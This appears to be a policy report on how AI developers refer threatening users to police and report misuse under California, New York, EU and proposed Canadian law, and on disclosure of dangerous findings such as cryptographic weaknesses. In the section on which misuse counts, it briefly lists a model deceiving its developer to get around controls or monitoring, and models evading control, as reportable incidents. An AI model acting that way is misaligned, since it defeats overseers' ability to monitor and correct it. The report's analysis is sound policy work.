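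In the South Korean case, Anthropic sent the man's message and user details to the FBI, which alerted South Korea's national police. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a tactical unit stood by while officers checked for explosives. On the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) adds that the police traced him through his IP address. He said he had disliked Claude's answers and lost his temper.

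The delays are hard to reconcile with the idea of an emergency. Eight days passed between the South Korean message and the visit, and about four between the August threat and Anthropic's call. If either man had been serious, the police might have come too late. A slower review does give staff time to look for evidence that the user was joking, but in these cases it did not stop the referrals.

Anthropic's staff sometimes doubted the threats they reported. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the Standard obtained. Anthropic reported threats against its people to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. In five cases, the user had made the threat in a Claude conversation or a customer support chat, and the company gave the police identifying details. The analyst who reported a bomb threat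 in July told officers he did not find it credible because the day had passed without an attack. In an August case, an employee said he was not worried for his safety but wanted the incident on record.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This suggests a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible", since the harm does not have to be imminent and can be to property as well as people. The policy permits Anthropic to share data in these cases but does not tell users when it will.

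Bans and referrals do not always go together at Anthropic either. In June it reported a man in Oklahoma who had threatened, during an argument about a refund, to come to its office with a pistol. A security employee had found a history of violence in a background check and considered the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man said that Anthropic was right to report him and that he still had his account.

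Apart from the Florida case, all these threats were against Anthropic. A company has a reason to protect its own staff, and it can act quickly because it knows who the target is. The cases also became known partly through the records of Anthropic's local police. So these cases are poor evidence of how readily Anthropic reports a user who threatens a former partner or a school.

OpenAI has made at least one such referral since Tumbler Ridge. In August 2026 it told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to kill his former girlfriend, and the police arrested him. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) judges that the referral plausibly prevented harm. The man gave a target and a plan, so he might also have met OpenAI's older, stricter criteria.

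### What human review has to achieve

As with other rare crimes, most flags for planned violence are false alarms. In a hypothetical service with 900 million users, one in a million, or 900 people, are planning an attack. The company's classifier catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 891 planners and about 900,000 other people.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
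|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 899,999,100 |
| Flagged | 891 | about 900,000 |
| Not flagged | 9 | about 899.1 million |

About one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If the company passed every flag to the police, they would investigate roughly 900,000 innocent people to find 891 planners. Even a much better classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of harmless users would flag 90,000 of them, about a hundred for every planner.

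Human reviewers have to do the rest. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of the planners they see, which is 802 people. The quality of the referrals then depends on how often they mistake a harmless user for a dangerous one:

| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer | Innocent people reported | Planners reported | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 802 | 8% |
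| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 802 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 802 | 90% |

For even half of the referrals to be correct, reviewers must clear more than 999 of every 1,000 harmless users while still recognising most of the planners. They have to do this from text alone, without visiting the person, speaking to the family or checking for a gun. They also see only those harmless users whose messages looked dangerous enough to trigger the classifier.

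Staffing is the easier part. At ten minutes each, reviewing 900,000 flags would take about 150,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 people, which a large company can afford. More staff would allow longer reviews, but extra time helps only if the conversation contains evidence that distinguishes a plan from a joke.

The invented figures leave out some things that make the real task easier. A company can combine many messages over several weeks, and someone with a plan may return to the subject in a way that someone who is only angry does not. The police also investigate before they charge anyone. The task is also harder in other ways, especially because some people who plan violence never mention it to a chatbot and many who mention a plan would never carry it out.

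### How low the threshold should be

The argument for a lower threshold is that an unnecessary police visit is frightening, but most people recover from it, whereas a shooting can kill. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is really planning an attack, *B* the benefit of reporting the user if so, and *C* the harm of reporting them if not. Reporting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Someone who thinks that stopping one attack justifies 99 mistaken visits should therefore want the company to report anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of planning one. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard sounds much stricter.

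There is also a more practical argument. A company that bans a user for violent plans and tells no one may leave the public worse informed than if it had kept watching, as the Tumbler Ridge case suggests. OpenAI treated a ban as the milder option, but the ban did not make the user less dangerous. She opened another account, which the company failed to connect to her, so it lost track of someone it had already identified, and nobody outside the company knew there was anything to look for.

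Eby's demand for one national threshold responds to the further problem that each company now decides for itself how much risk other people should bear. Until the lawsuits, companies faced little penalty for deciding badly. Canada's privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues against a lower threshold for reporting users to the police, saying it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents stored online, and a duty to report suspicious chats would presumably extend to all of it. He warns that if the threshold were too low, people could face police investigations over what they had written in private.

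The hypothetical example supports part of Geist's argument. Even if reviewers never made a mistaken referral, staff would have read the private conversations of 900,000 harmless people. The formula also leaves out how users would respond. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop telling it about violent thoughts, including some who might have sought help if it had suggested that. Those with serious plans can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can see their conversations.

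Malicious users could also exploit a low threshold for reporting users to the police. Futurism suggested that someone might impersonate another person and write threats to get armed police sent to that person's home, a practice known as swatting. Companies that identify users by email address or internet connection cannot always tell who was typing.

Geist accepts that, in hindsight, telling the police about Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but he thinks a company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. That standard is fairer to reviewers than judging them by an outcome they could not foresee. However, outsiders can apply it only if they know what the process was, and in the Tumbler Ridge case the public learned about the process from a letter to a minister and from lawsuits.

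Geist and Eby disagree about how much companies should report, but under either position a government could require every company to publish its threshold before the government decides whether to lower it. The Tumbler Ridge case strongly supports that requirement, as well as a rule that someone must look again at users banned for violence. It is weaker evidence for a general duty to report more people, because one terrible missed case does not show how many harmless users a lower threshold would expose to the police.

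### What companies publish about referrals

*AI Accomplices?*, a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Brinsa discusses the study alongside Anthropic's referrals and argues that Anthropic's policies leave out the steps that matter most to a user: who decides to call the police, how fast, what threshold applies, and what happens to conversations that staff read but do not report.

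Meta could not answer such questions about people who run its downloadable Llama models on their own machines. Comparing companies fairly would therefore require knowing which conversations each one can see before looking at what it does about violent ones.

No major developer appears to publish how many users it refers to the police for violence. OpenAI's transparency page gives exact numbers for government requests and child-safety reports but not for these referrals, although O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in February. Anthropic's San Francisco reports became public because a newspaper obtained police records.

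Geist proposed annual totals of disclosures to the police, which would not identify anyone. A total alone would be hard to interpret, since 500 referrals could result from careful or careless reporting. It would be much more useful with the number of accounts banned for violence, the typical time from flag to referral, and the number of cases in which the police found a real danger. Companies already have the first two figures, but they would need the police to tell them what happened to produce the third. In the cases described here, it was mostly journalists who found out.

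## Reporting misuse to regulators

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models by law to report certain serious events to a government office. Unlike police referrals, which concern a particular user, these reports concern an event and need not name anyone. The two American laws cover only disasters and a few failures of the developer's control over its model, so they leave out most of the crimes in companies' threat reports. The European law can require a report about a single death. None of the three laws requires a company to report a user who has threatened violence but has not hurt anyone.

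### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed an earlier bill on the same risks and then convened a working group to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

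New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses nearly the same definitions as California's law but gives developers much less time to report. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

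Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives specific deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

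| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the developer reports | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
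| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
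| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer there cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

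The first report can be brief, and the developer can add information later. Both states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, which matters for open-weight models because a victim may learn of an attack before the developer does.

The American penalties are small for the companies they apply to. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. Developers below that threshold must also report incidents, but neither law's penalties apply to them.

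The EU's Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

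### Which misuse counts

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

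Unless a criminal has stolen the model, misuse will usually qualify only if it is harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
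- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second list excludes more misuse than the numerical thresholds do. If a chatbot helped someone plan a mass shooting with ordinary guns, the shooting would not qualify however many people died, because the model would have done none of the three things. The Tumbler Ridge killings therefore fall outside both laws, and would do so even if they required far fewer deaths.

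The same condition applies to hacking. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated most of the attacks, but people chose the targets and reviewed the results. A court might well call that meaningful supervision. If so, a criminal who closely directed an AI agent could cause $5 billion of damage without creating a reportable incident, even though the same damage would be reportable if the agent had acted alone. This distinction makes sense in a law about losing control of AI, but less sense for finding out about serious crime.

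Both laws also exclude risk from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the idea of uplift, since it limits the risk covered to what the model adds. After an attack, a developer could argue that the attacker might have learned the same things from a textbook.

The EU's definition has no minimum number of victims. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

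- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this definition broad enough to cover some crimes. It is less clear whether an "incident" has occurred when a model works normally and a person uses its answer to hurt someone. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but only for the separate duty on "high-risk" AI systems, and expressly excluded Article 55.

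### Four invented incidents

These examples resemble cases that companies have disclosed, with invented details:

- **Threat of a shooting:** a man tells a chatbot that he will shoot people at his former workplace on Friday. He has not yet done anything.
- **Extortion:** a criminal uses an AI agent to steal data from 30 organisations, some of them in the EU, and demands payment. He chooses the targets and checks the agent's work. The victims lose $40 million in total.
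- **Espionage:** a foreign intelligence service uses AI agents to copy emails from 20 European ministries and companies. Its officers direct the operation, and the victims' systems keep running.
- **Blocked weapons request:** a user asks for help making a biological weapon, and a classifier blocks every answer.

| Incident | California and New York | European Union | What would change the answer |
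|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of a shooting | Not reportable, because there is no harm and the model did nothing the laws list | Not reportable, because the threat has not led to harm | In the EU, a death to which the model contributed. In the two states, even a completed shooting would not qualify |
| Extortion | Not reportable, because the losses are too small and a person supervised the agent | Probably reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property | In the two states, a single unsupervised attack that cost more than $1 billion |
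| Espionage | Not reportable, because there are no injuries or large property losses and people directed the agents | Possibly reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach or a breach of data protection rules | In the two states, an unsupervised attack with damage above the limit |
| Blocked weapons request | Not reportable, because no harm resulted | Not reportable, because no harm resulted | An attack using the model's expert help that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people in the two states' definition, or at least one person in the EU's |

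California and New York would not require a developer to report any of the four cases. Under the EU rules, a developer would have good reason to report the extortion, but whether to report the espionage would be harder to judge.

The 24-hour rule does not cover the threat of a shooting, even though the user could kill someone within days. The rule only shortens the reporting deadline for a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, and the threat is not such an incident.

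Extortion campaigns are also hard to measure against the $1 billion threshold. If an attack on one software provider cost each of 200 customers $6 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer would have to decide whether this was one incident or 200. Both laws count intangible property, so stolen data might count as a loss, but they exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

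A blocked request never counts as an incident, though it may be the earliest sign that someone is trying to build a weapon. The state laws address that danger mainly by requiring developers to warn of feasible misuse. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule (which, in New York, the office must accept). It may remove details from a public document to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must explain the removal as far as it safely can. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

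As a result, the state laws require much more disclosure about what a model could help someone do than about what people have tried to do with it. Companies' regular threat reports remain almost entirely voluntary.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one did not remove the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Overriding them would take an act of Congress or a court decision.

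Members of Congress have drafted such an act more than once. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft appears to have become law.

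A federal reporting rule could coexist with the state laws unless Congress abolished the state duties. California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

### What outsiders can learn about the reports

The public has no right to see the incident reports that developers send to California or New York. The states may share these reports with other government bodies, and each must produce a yearly summary without company names. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 1 January 2028, so neither is due yet. A developer could have filed a report in California in 2026 without the public knowing.

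Enforcement would be easier to see, because California's attorney general has to bring a civil case to collect a penalty. New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act before it takes effect in January. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

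California's first summary may report no incidents. That would be weak evidence that criminals made little use of AI during the year, because the thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Thousands of frauds and break-ins could have occurred without any being large or autonomous enough to qualify.

Employees may reveal some of what the summaries leave out. SB 53 protects staff who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. It would probably not protect a reviewer who thought the company should have warned the police about one violent user, because that danger is not catastrophic as SB 53 defines it and the company's silence does not violate the law. Other employment laws might still protect the reviewer.

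### Canada's proposed law

On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Most public attention went to its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill also covers AI chatbots and would create a new regulator.

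Under Canada's bill, companies that run chatbots would have a duty to act responsibly. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, they would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and "implement emergency measures in crisis situations". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that these measures would cover self-harm, suicide and violence. The bill would therefore address dangerous conversations before anyone is hurt, unlike the American laws.

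The bill also addresses when companies should call the police. According to a commentary in The Epoch Times that criticizes the bill's effect on privacy, it includes provisions on referral in a crisis and on disclosing the criteria for escalating a case to the police. British Columbia's premier had asked for every company to use the same threshold, but publishing the criteria would not by itself achieve that.

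British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the online safety bill could not come soon enough, even though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code as well, to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

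By 5 November the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. The bill still needed a final Commons vote and Senate approval, so it had not created any duties for AI companies. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objected that it leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. One member of Parliament defended this, saying a bill that settled everything would run to 1,500 pages. Until those regulations exist, companies cannot know exactly what the crisis duties would require.

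### Whether the duties should be broader

The main argument for broader reporting duties is that authorities learn of a risk late if developers report only after harm occurs. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the law's definition of a reportable incident mostly leaves out the attempts at misuse that would reveal an emerging risk. If a developer blocks a serious request for help with a biological weapon, SB 53 does not require it to tell health and security officials, who might want to know.

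Combining reports from several companies would also make them more useful. If the same group tries three developers' models and is blocked each time, each company sees only one failed attempt, but an office that received all three reports could see that the group kept trying. Companies already share some of this information privately, but they choose when and with whom.

Over-reporting is the most practical objection. A company that fails to report can face a penalty, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. A cautious company will therefore report whenever *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that an event legally counts, *F* is the penalty for missing it and *c* is the cost of a report. With a penalty of $1 million and a cost of $1,000 per report, it would report anything with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of counting. With a penalty of $30 million, which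 is 3 per cent of $1 billion in revenue, the threshold falls to about 0.003 per cent.

The formula exaggerates the effect, since regulators would rarely impose the maximum penalty for an honest mistake, but it explains why vague definitions and large penalties are a bad combination. The Epoch Times commentary makes this argument about Bill C-34, which would allow penalties of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. It predicts that companies unsure of their obligations would monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. That weakens the prediction, though a company might still search to protect itself.

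Legal caution can also make companies report less. A developer may worry that plaintiffs will obtain its report and use it as an admission. It might then have lawyers write every report as vaguely as possible, or avoid investigating a doubtful case, because the time limit for reporting starts only once it has discovered something. Keeping reports confidential reduces this problem but also withholds the information from the public. New York also states that the RAISE Act does not give private individuals a right to sue over violations.

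Exempting a report of a user's private conversations from public records requests keeps it from the public, but the state may still pass it to other agencies. A user whose messages a company has misread could end up in several government files without knowing it. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

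The risk to users' privacy depends on what a report contains. On California's form, developers give a short description of the incident and do not have to include a name or a chat log. A duty to report serious blocked attempts could work the same way. The company would withhold the user's identity unless the police obtained an order or the case met the threshold for a referral. If ten developers each reported 500 such attempts a year, the regulator would receive 5,000 short reports, or about 20 per working day. If developers instead had to report everything their classifiers flagged, the regulator could receive millions of reports, most of them about harmless people.

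The case for broader reporting duties is strongest for a few kinds of events, such as persistent attempts to get help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, provided that a person reviews them first and the reports don't name users. It is much weaker for threats by individual users. A regulator can do little with an anonymous report that someone may attack a school on Friday, and a report that names the user is in effect a police referral, with the same risk of error.

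## Deciding what to leave out of a warning

California and New York let a developer remove details from a public document to protect public safety, but the developer still has to work out which details are dangerous. A detail that helps a defender recognise an attack can also help a criminal carry one out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Correction, the usual remedy for a harmful falsehood, does not work when the information is true.

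Bostrom's examples of dangerous information include specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can also be dangerous, because someone who learns that a thing is possible may work out the details. Even pointing to facts that are already public can add risk by showing criminals which ones are worth pursuing. Leaving the technical details out of a warning therefore removes only part of the risk. If a company announces that its model can find flaws in banking software, criminals learn where to look, even if the announcement describes no particular flaw.

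### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security has an established way of handling such information, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first tells whoever can fix it, usually the software's maker. The maker writes a fix, users install it, and the researcher publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix, because without a deadline a maker could leave the flaw in place indefinitely. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix is released before publishing, so that users have time to install it.

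Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 computers and the maker needs 30 days to fix it. Attackers who know the details can break into 1 per cent of the remaining vulnerable computers each day. If a researcher publishes the details at once, attackers break into about 26,000 computers before the fix is ready. If the researcher waits until nine in ten owners have installed the fix, attackers break into about 2,600 in the first 30 days after publication. Waiting helps less if criminals already know about the flaw, because owners then don't know about attacks that are under way.

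### A rule for choosing details

A developer can apply similar reasoning to each detail in a warning, and should publish the detail if doing so would help defenders prevent more harm than it would help attackers add. Only the effects of publication count, so a detail adds no harm if criminals already know it and prevents none if defenders cannot use it.

Including an indicator of compromise in a warning is usually easy to justify. If a developer publishes a web address that a criminal group uses to control hacked computers, a network administrator can block it within minutes and search old records for connections to it. The group already knows its own address, and other criminals gain almost nothing. The main drawback is that the group learns that someone has found the address and moves elsewhere, so investigators may wait a few days while victims secure their systems. Publication is harder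 to justify if the address belongs to an innocent business whose server the group has taken over, because it could lead other criminals to a vulnerable machine. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report partly because it contained no indicators.

A developer that discloses a criminal workflow should publish the outline and privately share with other AI developers the exact requests that got past its model's safeguards. OpenAI's account of fake law firms that offered to recover lost money helps anyone who receives such an offer, and fraudsters already know the trick. The exact requests don't help victims, who never see them, but another fraudster could copy them. Other developers could use them to test their own safeguards.

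The details of a biological test result also differ widely in how much they would help defenders and attackers. When Anthropic published the average scores from its 2025 uplift trial, it gave governments and the public evidence about whether the model needed stronger safeguards. A would-be attacker learned at most that the model might be useful. Publishing which mistakes the model corrected in someone's plan would be far more dangerous, because an attacker could use that information immediately, while defenders might need months or years to develop a vaccine or a better detection method. Only the officials and outside testers who need such a finding should receive it.

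The rule is harder to apply than these examples suggest, because the developer has to estimate both quantities and has a commercial interest in the answer. If it withholds a detail about a safeguard that failed for weeks, outsiders can't tell whether the detail is dangerous, embarrassing or both. Details that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. If *D* and *A* are close, the developer has a reason to wait, because it can't take back a detail once it has published it. But waiting is also harmful if people are being hurt in the meantime.

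### Why software flaws are a special case

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), warned AI researchers against simply adopting the practices of computer security. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and get it to everyone who needs it.

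Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The maker can write one fix and send it to every user, and somebody else might well have found the flaw anyway. No company can send out a fix for the loneliness that romance scammers exploit, or for the human body's vulnerability to a new virus. A developer that publishes a dangerous biological detail and expects defenders to respond as they do to software flaws could be badly wrong.

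Shevlane and Dafoe's argument does not justify secrecy about every danger outside software. Banks can delay suspicious payments once they know how a scam works, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen their orders. They were also writing about research papers, which normally contain much more usable detail than a company's warning.

A flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it, has features of both kinds of danger. Cryptography runs as software, but no single maker can repair a weakness in the mathematics. Everyone has to replace the algorithm, and two computers can use the new one only if both support it.

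### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported no attack, so they were warning about feasible misuse.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
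|---|---|---|
| What is weak | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet" | The names of the algorithms |
| The flaw | It lies in the underlying mathematics and has always existed | How much it weakens them, and whether an attack is practical |
| The discovery | Each company made its own, "in recent months" | Their methods and the exact dates |
| What remains safe | The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency | – |
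| What to do | Move to those standards, as the US government advises | Which existing systems to replace first |

Post-quantum standards are newer algorithms that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's encryption. The companies say these algorithms rely on different mathematics that does not have the weaknesses.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the first recipient was a government instead of a software maker. The government can set standards and order its own agencies to change their systems. But it also includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses,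 a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

#### What the American and British agencies said

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. That day, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

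The NSA's notice also contained the phrase "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) applies that phrase to the discoveries alone, and adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a longer passage that is less contradictory. There, the NSA describes the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" as a significant threat, and warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Neither notice clearly explained that a danger can be serious for secrets that must last twenty years without threatening anyone's bank account this week.

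Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid but that there was "no immediate threat", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The NCSC urged organisations to act on its existing timetable, which gives them until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems.

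#### How markets reacted

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures that rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, a common type, and nobody had told them whether the weaknesses affected it. The joint statement did not settle the question. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement's release, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to the Rupture Brief. These prices are evidence of investors' uncertainty, not of how serious the flaw is, since most traders knew no more about the mathematics than anyone else.

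#### Why Anthropic published earlier findings

Anthropic had been much more open about two earlier sets of results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that outside cryptographers judged this research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

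The publication rule explains the difference fairly well. The earlier results were almost useless to attackers but could help cryptographers choose and improve algorithms. The December discoveries concern cryptography that people rely on today, so publishing the method could do much more harm.

### What the secrecy cost

Without the withheld details, outsiders could not check how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government said whether the flaws break the affected algorithms or only weaken some assumptions behind them. Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because he works for neither company. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say how anyone had tested the discovery.

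According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), once the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK is available, anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the real attack.

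Defenders could act on the general advice but could not set good priorities. A hospital might have a thousand systems that use several algorithms between them, and it cannot replace them all at once. If it knew which algorithm was weakest, it could start with the systems that use that algorithm to protect data that must stay secret for a long time. Soghoian also fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. NIST, which would normally guide civilian organisations, named no algorithms in its short statement of 3 December.

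Rumours supplied the missing details. Soghoian collected several accounts from prominent people:

- Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods behind today's web encryption, were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
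- The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the notices.

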